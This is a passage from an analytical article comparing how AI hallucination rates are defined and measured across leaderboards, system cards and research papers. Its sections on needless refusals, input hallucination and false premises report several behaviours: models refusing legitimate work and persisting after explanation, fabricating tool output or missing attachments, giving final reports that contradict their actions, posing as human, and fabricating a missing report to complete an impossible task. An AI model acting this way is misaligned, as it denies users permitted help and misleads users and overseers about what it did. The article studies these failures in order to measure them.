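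For each of these models, the average summary length is the same on both lists to a tenth of a word. Vectara apparently rescored the same summaries, yet GPT-4's hallucination rate fell by 40% and Llama 2 7B's doubled. Llama 2 7B's rate had been less than twice GPT-4's, and was now more than six times as high.

Comparing hallucination rates from old articles can therefore be misleading. When the same classifier grades GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the rate falls only from 1.8% to 1.5%. OpenAI would seem to have halved its rate if one compared the 3.0% reported for GPT-4 in 2023 with the 1.5% reported for GPT-4o in 2025.

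### How well graders match human judgement

The "benign" label comes from a dataset that researchers, most of them at Vectara, built from the leaderboard's summaries. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, asked 11 annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, to mark up 750 summaries. These were the work of ten models, each summarising the same 75 passages. The annotators could give any part of a summary one of these labels:

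- *Questionable*: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- *Benign*: it is clearly a hallucination, but a reader would accept or welcome it because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.
- *Unwanted*: it is clearly a hallucination and isn't benign. Either the passage contradicts it (intrinsic), or it is untrue and the passage gives no basis for it (extrinsic).

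A summary with none of these is labeled consistent, and a summary with several gets the most severe label. Added information that is true can't be classed as extrinsic here, although it can be in Ji and colleagues' scheme.

Even expert annotators found the labels hard to apply. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When the annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It was 0.68 when benign was added as a third option and 0.58 when questionable was added instead.

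The automatic detectors did poorly. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of acceptable ones it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The best detector, which used GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim, scored 62%. Vectara's HHEM-2.1 scored 55%, and GPT-4o with the FACTS instructions scored 52%. For most of the detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations, rather than trivial ones, that they had passed as consistent.

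These near-chance scores understate how accurate the classifier would be on an ordinary set of summaries. Bao and colleagues deliberately picked summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and left out the obvious cases that detectors get right. But models with rates of 1% or 2% differ by only a few summaries, so the hard cases could well decide their order on the leaderboard.

The treatment of benign additions also affects which grader looks best. The DeepSeek study counted them as hallucinations, and the classifier easily beat the language models because it flagged so many benign additions. FaithBench's comparison of detectors counted them as acceptable, so flagging one was an error, and GPT-4o with a simple instruction scored 56%, about the same as HHEM-2.1. The two studies also used different samples, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the DeepSeek results are a poor basis for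 choosing a grader if a developer wants to ignore harmless additions.

The ranking of the summarising models changes with the definition as well:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All, including benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |

The rates are high because the summaries were hard cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third of the ten models when only unwanted hallucinations count, and drops to seventh when all three kinds do. Out of 75 summaries per model, GPT-4o has 3 fewer with hallucinations than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, if only unwanted ones count, and 4 more if all three kinds do. These differences are too small to prove anything about OpenAI's progress, but they show how a model that invents less and explains more could appear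 to be getting worse.

### Model generations on the old leaderboard

The August 2025 version of the old leaderboard covered more than a hundred models from several generations, all graded by HHEM-2.1. Vectara had each model summarise 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and calculated every rate from the 831 that no model had refused. The list therefore shows change over time much better than figures taken from different years.

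| Company | Older model | Rate | Newer model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 17.4% | Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 14.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 2.6% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 5.9% | Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek | V2.5 | 2.4% | V3.1 | 5.5% |

The rate fell sharply for Anthropic and Google and rose for DeepSeek. The changes for Meta and OpenAI are small enough to be due to chance. Most of Anthropic's improvement came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate was 4.6%, and the company's later models stayed within half a percentage point of that.

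The apparent trend can change with the choice of start or end point. OpenAI's rate rose from 2.4% for o1 to 6.8% for o3, then fell to 1.4% for GPT-5, or 4.9% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had a rate of 0.8%, so the 2.6% for its successor looks like a threefold increase. In spring 2025, when o3 was new, a journalist could find several recent increases on this list, even though most of the 2023 models had far higher rates than the new ones.

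### The replacement of November 2025

By late 2025 the best models had such similar scores on the old test that it was hardly useful for comparing them. In November, Vectara introduced a new leaderboard with over 7,700 articles, each up to 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The articles cover law, medicine, finance and technology as well as news, and about half are complex texts such as a computer chip manual.

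The instructions are stricter too. The old prompt told the model to stick to the passage. The new one also tells it not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, to keep the tone of the original, and to use a set sentence if it can't summarise the passage. It limits the summary to a fifth of the length of the text, which would have held R1 to two words for the article about *Weekly Idol*.

The rates rose, as Vectara had expected. At launch the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's new Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b were all above 10%. These six models can all reason before they answer.

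Some of the same models had been on the old leaderboard a few months earlier:

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning | above 10% |

A graph that joined the two tests' results would show GPT-5's hallucination rate at least doubling between August and November 2025, although the main change was to the test. No single conversion factor can correct for this, because the change hardly affected Flash-Lite's rate but more than quadrupled gpt-oss-120b's, reversing the two models' order.

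Article length alone could explain a good part of the increase. The classifier gives one verdict per summary, and longer articles usually need longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be unsupported. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for complex ones.

The denominator has also changed. The old rates covered only documents that every model had summarised, while each model's new rate covers all the documents it summarised. A model that doesn't summarise difficult articles is now tested on an easier set than its rivals. Vectara limits this problem in its list of the 25 best models by including only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

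The new rates start a new series, so they can't show whether models have become less faithful since 2023. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% and Flash-Lite's 3.3% isn't evidence of a decline between generations either, because Gemini 3 Pro is a large reasoning model and Flash-Lite is a small, cheap one.

### Whether a true addition should count

The best argument for counting true additions as hallucinations is that a summary is a claim about its source. Another article in Vectara's study reported that police searching a warehouse had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", which R1's summary described as a cannabis grow house. Most people skimming the news would welcome the clearer word, but it could do serious harm in a lawyer's summary of a police statement. The prosecution may have to prove what the plants were, and the summary would attribute to the police something they never stated.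 This would be equally harmful if the plants turned out to be cannabis.

A lawyer also can't tell a true addition from a false one without checking it elsewhere, which defeats much of the purpose of a summary. Vectara describes factual accuracy in health care and law as "non-negotiable". The instructions in its test also forbid outside knowledge, so a model that adds "South Korean" has not followed them, even if the detail is helpful.

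The case is much weaker for casual use. Someone deciding whether to watch *Weekly Idol* is better off knowing where the show comes from. The case would be stronger if adding true details led a model to add more false ones, but the DeepSeek study gives little sign of this. R1 made nearly five times as many benign additions as V3 and had almost the same number of other hallucinations.

So a law firm should count every unsupported statement, while most other users should care mainly about the ones that aren't benign. Benign additions shouldn't count as evidence that newer models make more things up, because they aren't false. The jump from 3.9% to 14.3% is therefore weak evidence that R1 was less truthful than V3, but better evidence that it was worse at keeping to a supplied text, which still matters to a company that wants answers drawn only from its own documents.

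### From summaries to other tasks

Vectara claims more broadly that summarisation is "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". It reasons that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what each model learned in training, and that checking any statement on any subject would require a grader that knows everything. A grader can check a summary using only the article.

Emily Bender, the linguist who objects to the word "hallucination", argued in New Scientist's May 2025 article that a test based on summaries gives no information about how often a model is wrong when people use it for other tasks.

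The results for OpenAI's models support her. On the old leaderboard, o3 had a higher rate than o4-mini, 6.8% against 4.6%. But on PersonQA, where the models answer from memory, 33% of o3's answers were wrong, against 48% of o4-mini's. Size also matters less for summaries. Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had a rate of 3.7%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, though it can't store nearly as many facts. A model can do well on this test by staying close to the article's wording, and one that only copied out a few sentences would have a rate near zero.

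Vectara's narrower claim, that the test is a good guide to systems that search for documents and then have a model answer from them, is more plausible. The model in such a system does work from a supplied text, but it usually has to answer a particular question by combining several documents, some of them irrelevant. On HalluHard's research questions, 52% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were not supported by the work it cited, even with web search. Those questions were hard, and the rate was measured per claim rather than per summary, but a company that expects an error rate of 1% or 2% from such a system because of the old leaderboard will probably see a higher one.

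## Off-topic answers, broken instructions and invented inputs

Broad definitions of hallucination cover departures from the user's instructions as well as from a supplied text, which can put four quite different failures into one rate. With the press release about the bridge, they might look like this:

- *Off-topic answer*: the user asks who paid for the bridge, and the model correctly explains how engineers build steel bridges.
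- *Broken instruction*: the user asks for a summary that leaves out the repairs, and the model includes them.
- *Needless refusal*: the user wants help writing a complaint about the closure in March, and the model declines because the complaint might upset council staff.
- *Input hallucination*: the user forgets to attach the press release, and the model summarises it anyway.

An input hallucination always involves a falsehood, at least by implication, because the model writes as if it had read something it never received. A response that goes off topic, breaks an instruction or refuses needlessly fails to comply with the request, but it can still be entirely true.

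### Whether non-compliance is hallucination

The case for counting non-compliance as hallucination starts from the fact that a model receives the instruction and the press release together as one piece of text, and its output can depart from either. Huang and colleagues' category of "instruction inconsistency" rests on this idea. It would be odd to penalize a model for departing from the press release but not from the instruction just above it. Sometimes the two failures can't be separated, because when a prompt says "use only this text", every unsupported statement also breaks an instruction.

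The case against counting off-topic answers and broken instructions as hallucinations is that people worry about hallucination mainly because it can leave them believing something false. Someone who asked who paid for the bridge and got an answer about steel has learned nothing false, and can see that the question wasn't answered. Developers also have other tests for whether a model follows instructions. IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, uses only instructions that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 labels fabrication and failures to follow instructions separately in its examples of failed research work.

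An accurate summary that is far too long is a good test of both arguments. Suppose the user sets a limit of 50 words and the model writes 150, all supported by the press release. Supporters of the broad definition would point out that the summary departs from the prompt. But a tester who records this as a hallucination can't identify a hallucinated claim. If the summary contains 12 claims, the claim-level rate is 0%, while the answer-level rate is 100%. The tester also has to decide whether a 51-word summary counts as a hallucination. The user can see that the text is too long and can fix it by cutting.

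An answer-level rate already penalises models that write too much, because each extra claim might be unsupported. Also counting the broken word limit as a hallucination would penalise them twice.

So the overlong summary shouldn't count as a hallucination. But some non-compliant answers mislead the user. If the user asks when the bridge will reopen and the model replies "March", which is when the bridge closes, the user will think it reopens in March. If the user asks for confirmed dates only and the model lists a provisional one, the user will think the council has confirmed it. A sensible rule is to count an answer as a hallucination if a reader who took it as a reply to the request would believe something false, and otherwise to count it as a failure to follow instructions.

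### Instruction following across generations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an automated behavioral audit that tracks broken instructions. (Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model, and Mythos has fewer restrictions.) The audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. In each of roughly 4,100 sessions, one AI model plays the user, sets up the tools and tries to provoke bad behavior from the model being tested. Another model then reads the session and scores it for several dozen faults. One fault is ignoring explicit constraints, which means the tested model breaks appropriate limits that a user or business has set on its actions in the prompt.

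Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely to ignore such constraints than its other recent models. Every model faced the same scenarios, so this is decent evidence of progress between generations. However, it concerns orders such as "don't delete anything" more than word limits, and Anthropic's own Mythos 5 did the judging. The scores also don't measure the share of instructions that a model breaks. They run up to 10 and include many sessions in which the fault could hardly arise, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

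On factual questions in the public part of AA-Omniscience, however, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A hallucination rate that included broken instructions could have hidden the increase in wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, false answers rise from 30 to 40 per 1,000 while answers that break an instruction fall from 90 to 50, with no overlap between the two groups. The combined rate falls from 12% to 9%, even though the number of false answers rises by a third.

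### Needless refusals

A needless refusal differs from an abstention because the model could have done what the user wanted. Anthropic gave several examples in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product, declined to discuss published research on viruses, and treated an ambiguous question about a colleague's schedule as a sign of hostile intent. It usually kept refusing even after the user explained the context.

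Anthropic also measures how often its models hesitate to help with legitimate AI safety research. Mythos Preview refused at least part of the request in 18% of cases, up from 12% for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, Opus 4.8 refused slightly less often than Opus 4.6, and in June, Mythos 5 had the lowest rate so far.

A hallucination rate that included refusals would have counted this increase against Mythos Preview, even though it had the highest net scores of any Claude model on closed-book questions at the time. The reverse happened in July, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models, but slightly more factual hallucination than Opus 4.8. Refusals and false statements can move in opposite directions because a model that attempts more requests has more chances to get something wrong. Adding the two together hides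 much of the change in each.

A refusal can also contain a false statement. If a model declines to summarise an attached file because it "can't open attachments", when it can, the response is both a needless refusal and an input hallucination.

### Tools and files that aren't there

Anthropic tests input hallucination with two sets of 500 prompts. In the first set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file, execute a command or query a database, but the model has no tool to do this and hasn't been told that it has one. The model should say that it lacks the tool, and perhaps suggest what the user could run instead. Anthropic counts the response as a hallucination if the model makes up output and leads the user to think that a tool produced it.

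In the second set, the prompt is missing something. The user mentions an attachment that isn't there or a conversation that never took place, or a template has an empty slot where the text should be. The model should ask for what is missing.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives results for four models. Anthropic publishes the share of prompts on which a model did not hallucinate, so its 85% for Mythos Preview appears here as 15%.

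| Model | Hallucination rate, missing tools | Hallucination rate, missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |

Earlier models did far worse on the tool prompts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the April card, gives avoidance rates of 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 84.8% for Mythos Preview, which correspond to hallucination rates of about 65%, 74% and 15%. The Mythos Preview rate matches the figure Anthropic later published in the text of its June card. Anthropic also read the answers and found that earlier models often wrote a fake tool call and then a fake result, as though a command had run, while Mythos Preview consistently wrote that it had no such tool.

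The fall from 74% to 15% exaggerates the improvement, because Anthropic built the tool set from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on conversations with flagged errors had a similar bias. Opus 4.6 presumably still avoids hallucinating on about a quarter of these prompts because its answers vary between attempts. Opus 4.5 probably shares many of its successor's weaknesses, although the prompts weren't chosen for its failures. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports a rate of only 38% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but it is hard to tell whether that model was more reliable or just fails on different prompts.

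The four models in the table are easier to compare, since Anthropic didn't choose the prompts because any of them had failed on them. Across both sets, Mythos Preview hallucinated on about 105 prompts, Opus 4.7 on about 95, Opus 4.8 on about 70 and Mythos 5 on about 155. Mythos 5's total was more than twice that of Opus 4.8, which was released less than two weeks earlier. The whole increase from Mythos Preview, the earlier model in the same line, came from the missing-material prompts, where the rate tripled from 6% to 18%. With 500 prompts in that set, chance can't plausibly explain the rise.

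This is a real case of a newer model hallucinating more. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. The same tendency helped on closed-book questions, where Mythos 5 had a higher net score than Opus 4.8 on all four of Anthropic's tests, though it also gave more wrong answers on three of them. Attempting an answer is reasonable when a model may know it, but makes no sense when the user has forgotten to attach the file and the model has no way to know its contents.

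A low rate on these prompts isn't enough to show that a model describes its situation correctly, because a model that always claimed to have no tools or attachments would score perfectly. The test also needs matching prompts where the tools and files are present, to measure how often the model wrongly denies having them.

### A new measure with the same name

The honesty sections of Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 no longer include the two sets of prompts. In the September card, "input hallucination" is one of the behavioral audit scores. It means inventing or seriously misrepresenting "the contents of files, tool outputs, or past user turns". Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models.

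This result doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 reversed the rise seen in June. The new definition includes misreporting a file that the model did receive. This is ordinary unfaithfulness, and the old test had no such cases. A model could become better at reading real files while still inventing missing ones. The audit also gives average scores, while the earlier test gave percentages, so putting them on one graph would be meaningless.

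The September card also includes a series that is closer to a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training tasks in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared group of tasks, this happened in 0.59% of attempts by Opus 4.6 and 0.46% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rates for later models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher, and behavior during training may differ from behavior with real users. But the tasks and the classifier stayed the same, so the fall of about two thirds from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 suggests that false claims about a model's own work are getting rarer, even though invented attachments became more common for a while.

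In the June card, Anthropic also counted pretending to be human as a false statement about the model's situation. It gave models the role of a named professional, such as a fertility counsellor, and had a user ask, usually directly, whether they were talking to a person. Mythos 5 admitted to being an AI in 99% of cases. Anthropic then wrote a harder set with stronger instructions to stay in character and less direct questions, such as a request to check the counsellor's credentials or arrange a meeting. Mythos 5 admitted to being an AI in only 58% of these, so changing the prompts alone raised its failure rate from 1% to 42%.

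Counting non-compliance as hallucination also causes a practical problem in these scenarios. When the business has told the model to pose as a human, the model can only comply by saying something false. A tester who counted both false statements and broken instructions as hallucinations would have to mark the model down whatever it answered.

### Questions with false premises

Suppose a user asks which engineer designed a bridge's third lane, when the bridge has only two. If the model makes up an engineer, its answer is a fabrication because it states something false about the world. But the model has also accepted the user's false premise and answered the question. If it replies that there is no third lane, it contradicts the prompt and leaves the question unanswered. A crude test of instruction following could therefore score the made-up engineer higher than the correction.

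Anthropic has been unsure where these questions belong. Its May card for Opus 4.8 listed them among its tests of factual hallucination, but also used a false premise as an example of a problem related to "situational" hallucinations. That is Anthropic's newer name for errors about the model's own circumstances. The June card lists the questions only under factual hallucination. That seems the better place, since the model has all the material it needs and the false statement is about the world.

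To test this, Anthropic makes up concepts, theories and research, and asks about each in two ways. The direct version asks whether the thing exists, and the indirect version assumes that it does ("How is X typically applied?"). A model passes only if it rejects the premise both times. Anthropic calls it dishonest to reject the premise when asked directly but accept it when asked indirectly, because the model seems to be telling users what they want to hear. A model that accepts the premise both times also fails, but calling it dishonest would be unfair because it is consistently wrong.

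*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports pass rates on the premises of 56.7% for Haiku 4.5, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had just made the questions much harder because models were doing too well on the old ones, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier results in Opus 4.6's own system card. By June, Opus 4.8 had the best score, followed by Mythos 5. Both scored higher than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

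The models rank differently when the false premise is a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem. The user suggests the answer, either neutrally or with some pressure to agree, and Anthropic records how often the model still reaches the right one. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were essentially tied, and both beat all the Opus models, including Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that this version also measures ability. A model that can't solve the problem will fail even if it doesn't accept the user's answer, so a rising score may reflect better problem-solving as much as greater willingness to disagree.

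A model that can act on a computer may respond to a false premise by making it true. Anthropic gave models tasks it had made impossible, such as tagging a nonexistent report in a software project. An overeager model might create the report and tag it without telling the user. Opus 4.8 did this kind of thing less often than any earlier Claude model. Checking an overeager model's final message for false statements might find nothing wrong, since the report would by then exist and have the right tag.

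## Whether reasoning training raises the rates

OpenAI denied in 2025 that hallucinations are inherently more common in reasoning models. Anyone who thinks they are needs three premises:

1. Some reasoning models score worse on hallucination tests than the models before them.
2. Reasoning causes the difference, and not the model's size, its training data or some other part of its training.
3. The effect holds across kinds of error, from fabrication to non-compliance.

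Some reasoning models do hallucinate more than comparable ordinary models. On the summary leaderboard, DeepSeek's R1 is one example and QwQ-32B-Preview is another. Vectara found a rate of 16.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model from the same company. The gap was much smaller for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 1.8% with reasoning and 1.3% without. But other reasoning models have lower rates than their ordinary counterparts. On realistic prompts, the share of false claims for gpt-5-thinking was about half that of gpt-5-main, the ordinary model OpenAI released with it.

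### Why new releases can't settle the question

Companies usually change several things at once between models. The rise in hallucination rates from o1 to o3, both reasoning models, could come from more reasoning training, but OpenAI may also have changed the model's size, its data, or how strongly training pushed it to attempt an answer.

*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a 2025 blog post, argues that reasoning probably isn't the cause. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, showed the same pattern of fewer refusals and more hallucinations, while GPT-4.5 reduced both. This suggests that OpenAI changed something else in its training. This is weak evidence, though, because the post also compares successive releases.

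Two kinds of experiment give better evidence. Testing one model with its reasoning switched on and then off shows how writing out the steps affects its answers. To see what the training does, a tester can train the same base model in different ways and compare the results. The two experiments can give different results without contradicting each other. For example, training might make a model more likely to guess, while writing out the steps makes its guesses better.

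### R1's reasoning in V3's prompt

Vectara also combined the two models by adding R1's reasoning about each article to V3's prompt and asking V3 to use it to write a concise summary. V3 hallucinated in 3.3% of these summaries, compared with 3.9% when it worked alone and 14.3% for R1. When Vectara gave V3 no reasoning but added "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt, the rate was 1.5%.

So R1's reasoning text isn't enough to produce R1's hallucinations. If Vectara used the roughly one thousand articles on its leaderboard, the difference between 3.9% and 3.3% is about six summaries and could easily be chance, but the fall to 1.5% is probably real. Part of any fall might come from the request for a concise summary.

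The experiment doesn't test R1's training, because V3 never received it. Training could have changed how R1 turns its notes into a summary, for instance by making it more likely to add true details such as "South Korean". Vectara concluded that reasoning didn't seem to be the main cause and guessed that R1's training protocol might be. Both can be true if "reasoning" means the written steps and not the training that taught R1 to write them.

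### One model with reasoning on and off

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked six models 800 SimpleQA questions with reasoning on and off. They published the shares of right and wrong answers, which is enough to calculate all three rates:

| Model (off → on) | Correct | Error rate on all questions | Error rate on attempts | Guessing rate |
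|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 26% | 31% → 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 85% → 65% | 97% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 70% → 68% | 33% → 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 62% → 64% | 49% → 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 95% → 90% | 80% → 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 3% | 49% → 33% | 92% → 91% | 51% → 34% |

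Reasoning lowered the error rate on all questions for four models and raised it for two. Much of this movement comes from how often the models answered. Gemini attempted 42% of the questions without reasoning and 70% with it, and was about equally reliable either way. Qwen3-8B went from 81% to 33%, so it gave far fewer wrong answers without knowing any more. Only the two OpenAI models became much more reliable when they did answer. (The Claude comparison is less clean than the others, because its prompt changed as well. With reasoning on, the prompt told it to use up all its thinking tokens.)

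On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, whether reasoning appears to raise or lower GPT-5's hallucination rate depends on the denominator. One question asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. With reasoning, GPT-5's correct answers rose from 15% to 65%. Its error rate on all questions rose from 10% to 15%, and its guessing rate more than tripled, from 12% to 44%, but its error rate on attempts more than halved, from 42% to 19%.

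A modest amount of reasoning seems to help more than a large amount. Between the low and high reasoning settings, the error rate on all SimpleQA questions rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, while their accuracy hardly improved. The error rate fell by 4 points for xAI's Grok-3 mini. Changes in abstention account for both the rises and the fall. At the low setting, gpt-oss-20b had abstained on 95% of the questions where it made new errors at the high setting, while 93% of the errors that Grok avoided became abstentions rather than right answers.

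Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A model that never learned the year of an obscure award can't work it out from general principles, however long it thinks. But longer thinking can lead it to answer with what began as a guess. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year.

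Reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) calls it "thinking-induced hallucination" when a model is right without thinking and wrong with it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts, but that false statements in the reasoning hurt accuracy. The researchers sampled 100 attempts at each question, and attempts whose reasoning contained a false fact reached the right answer less often than other attempts at the same question. Because the comparison is within each question, differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the result.

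### Several reasoning levels in 2026

Results for newer models are also mixed. On HalluHard's legal questions, Fan and colleagues found that 46.4% of GPT-5.2's cited claims were hallucinated without reasoning, 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level they tried. In their separate set of short questions, reasoning had opposite effects on abstention, with GPT-5.2 abstaining more when it reasoned while DeepSeek's model did not.

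Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built simulated worlds so that a program knows the truth about every object in them. A hallucination is any claim that is false in the simulated world. In the simplest of these worlds, a grid of rooms, doors and hazards, medium reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rates of two Claude models, but it moved two kinds of error in opposite directions:

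| Model (off → medium reasoning) | Overall | Misreading what is in view | Mispredicting what an action will cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% → 6.4% | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% → 7.7% | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% |

A tester could show that reasoning reduces hallucination by asking more questions about what is in view, or that it increases hallucination by asking more about consequences. The result also depends on the definition of hallucination. Fan and colleagues treat faulty reasoning as separate from hallucination, and a wrong prediction about where a flood will spread looks more like faulty reasoning.

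More reasoning can raise a model's hallucination rate on one test and lower it on another. gpt-oss-20b made many more errors on SimpleQA as it reasoned more, but on *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models handle things that don't exist, its rate was lower at medium effort than at low. This may be partly because it often ran out of space before finishing at the higher settings. *PhantomBench* also found higher rates for reasoning models than for ordinary ones. The amount of reasoning alone can't explain that difference, so the training deserves a closer look.

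### One base model trained in different ways

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out something essential, such as the dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The paper compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and it did so even on mathematics and science questions, where it had improved accuracy.

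They also tested an open model family, Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved in the earlier stages and got worse in the last one, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. This is good evidence that training for correct answers can make a model abstain less often. But the grader, a small language model, matched human labels only 88% of the time. The effect of giving a model more room to reason was also unclear. With more room, s1.1's abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another, and o1's results were mixed.

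Some of the answers these models gave instead of abstaining aren't fabrications. A model that assumes a weight for the dog has invented part of the question, which is closer to input hallucination than to a false statement about the world.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, looked at closed-book questions and sorted reasoning models by how their developers had trained them. One method is imitation, in which a model learns to copy worked examples, often from a stronger model. Another is reinforcement learning, and many of the leading models get imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the change in the share of correct answers, compared with a related model without reasoning:

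| Training | Models | SimpleQA, points | TriviaQA, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Imitation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either half alone tends to increase it. On their measure, R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and V3 answered 23.8%, but R1 did worse than V3 on Vectara's summarization test.

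Their conclusion is stronger than their measurements allow, because they recorded only correct answers. This treats an abstention, or a response that repeats itself without ever answering, the same as a false answer. By this measure, o3 would hallucinate less than o1 because it got more PersonQA questions right, even though it also got twice as many wrong. The comparisons are also uneven. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which doesn't test the effect of reasoning training.

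Their results do show that different kinds of reasoning training can have different effects. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, still describes it as a matter of debate whether models trained with the full sequence hallucinate more.

### Reasoning and instruction following

The evidence on non-compliance is more consistent, but the effect is often small. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, told models to reason step by step before answering prompts from the instruction-following test IFEval. Of 14 models, 13 followed fewer instructions than they did without reasoning. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Reasoning helped with some demands, such as a strict format, but models also overlooked word limits or added helpful explanations that broke a rule.

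These drops come from a prompt, and most of the 14 models had no special reasoning training. The gaps were much smaller for models that had it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without extended thinking and 90.2% with it. V3 scored 85.2% and R1 scored 83.3%.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the cleaner experiment in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. They trained separate copies of four Qwen2.5 base models on the same collection of mathematics problems by imitation, by reinforcement learning, and by both in sequence. They then tested the models on 420 problems with added instructions, such as avoiding commas or ending on a fixed phrase. All 12 trained models fully followed the instructions less often than their base models. The general 7B model's rate fell from 16% to 8% after both kinds of training, while its average mathematics score rose from 14% to 33%. Most of the other drops were only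 one or two percentage points, or fewer than ten problems, so the consistent decline across models is more convincing than any single result.

These drops would raise the hallucination rate on a test that counts failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, but they don't show that reasoning models make more things up.

Reasoning training may also make models that read images less faithful to their input. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, and all eight did worse on tests of what a picture shows. But the Claude models in HalluWorld misread their input less often when they reasoned, so reasoning does not raise every kind of error in every model.

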